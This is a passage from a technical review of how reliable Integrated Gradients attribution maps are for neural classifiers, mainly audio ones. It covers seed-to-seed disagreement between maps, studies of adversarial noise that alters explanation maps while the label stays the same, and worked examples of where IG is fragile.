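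In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) include IG and argue that disagreement between maps comes from the networks rather than the attribution method. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a map which of two networks it came from. Their consistency score is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. IG scored 0 for convolutional networks on handwritten digits and 0.168 for networks on chest X-rays. These scores may overstate the disagreement. Maps that look almost identical could still score 0, because a small but systematic difference in a few pixels is enough to tell the two sets apart.

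The evidence that the networks cause the differences between maps is also incomplete. Watson and colleagues found that three measures of explanation quality were only weakly related to consistency, and reasoned that if the maps were faithful, the networks must be the source of the differences. But whether the maps are faithful is the question at issue. Their comparison of the networks' internal layers is better evidence, since the middle layers differed considerably between seeds while the last layers were similar.

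Other results make the assumption more plausible for Shen and colleagues' networks. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets and found that their explanations agreed strongly within one family of models, such as decision trees, but much less between families. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness and compared the maps that IG and three other methods produced. On tabular data, which included measurements of spoken letters, different initial weights generally produced the lowest agreement. The sources differed less on images. Shen and colleagues' nine networks belong to one family and started from the same pretrained weights, apart from the small layers added for each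 task, so they are probably more alike than networks trained from scratch.

The best evidence comes from their own word-masking results. Each score measures how a network responds when a word is missing. If nine networks respond most strongly to the loss of the same word, they rely on the same word, at least in that sense. So for intent, the main reason IG's word averages agree less than 60% of the time is probably the method or the averaging, not differences in the evidence the networks use. The networks could still use different sounds within that word, which would explain some disagreement on a finer scale. For speaker identity and gender, word masking doesn't show that the networks rely on the same evidence, so low agreement could come from the method, the networks or both.

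Any reliability test could also silence the same regions for every network and compare the drops in score. If the drops are similar but the maps differ, the networks are behaving alike and the attribution method is suspect. If the drops also differ, the maps may reflect real differences between the networks.

### Changing the map without changing the label

Two maps can also differ because the clip has changed slightly. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, looked for the worst such changes in three detectors of AI-generated songs, one of them an Audio Spectrogram Transformer. They took 100 recordings and searched for faint noise that would alter the Grad-CAM or LRP map as much as possible while the detector kept its label. Their own version of the attack minimises

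$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} + \lambda_1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{audible}} + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$ falls as the new map becomes less similar to the old one. The other two terms penalise noise that a listener could hear over the music and changes that could alter the label.

The average maps became visibly more diffuse. Automatic measures of sound quality stayed high, but the study reports no listening test. The transformer was the easiest detector to manipulate. Dense, broadband music such as rock was easier to attack than sparse music, probably because it hides more noise. Kitłowski and colleagues rank the combinations of detector and attack by a fragility score but publish only the ranks, so it is hard to tell how much a typical map changed.

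The study didn't test IG or any method that works the same way. IG should resist some attacks that defeat the plain gradient, because it averages gradients over the whole path. For the saturated function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, raising $x$ from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the gradient from 1 to 0 but the IG score only from 0.99 to 1. Completeness also fixes the total of the attributions, though not how it is divided, as long as the output and the baseline stay the same. An attack that preserves only the label can change the output, and therefore the total.

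IG isn't immune, however. Suppose a classifier takes the maximum over time, as Dumpis and Virtanen's does for its internal features, and a clip contains two barks of strengths $u$ and $v$:

| $F = \max(u, v)$ | IG for the first bark | IG for the second bark |
|---|---|---|
| $u = 1.01$, $v = 1.00$ | 1.01 | 0 |
| $u = 1.00$, $v = 1.01$ | 0 | 1.01 |

With silence as the baseline, the stronger bark remains stronger along the whole path and gets the entire score. Changing the barks' strengths by 1%, which is less than a tenth of a decibel if strength means amplitude, can move the entire score to the other bark while the output stays at 1.01. Removing either bark would hardly change the output, so neither map describes the evidence well.

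An attack is also a search for the worst case, so it doesn't show how often maps change under ordinary noise. Testing this for IG would require running the same search against IG maps and comparing the result with random noise of equal level. The test would also need to silence the marked regions before and after the attack, because a faithful map must change if the noise makes the classifier depend on different regions.
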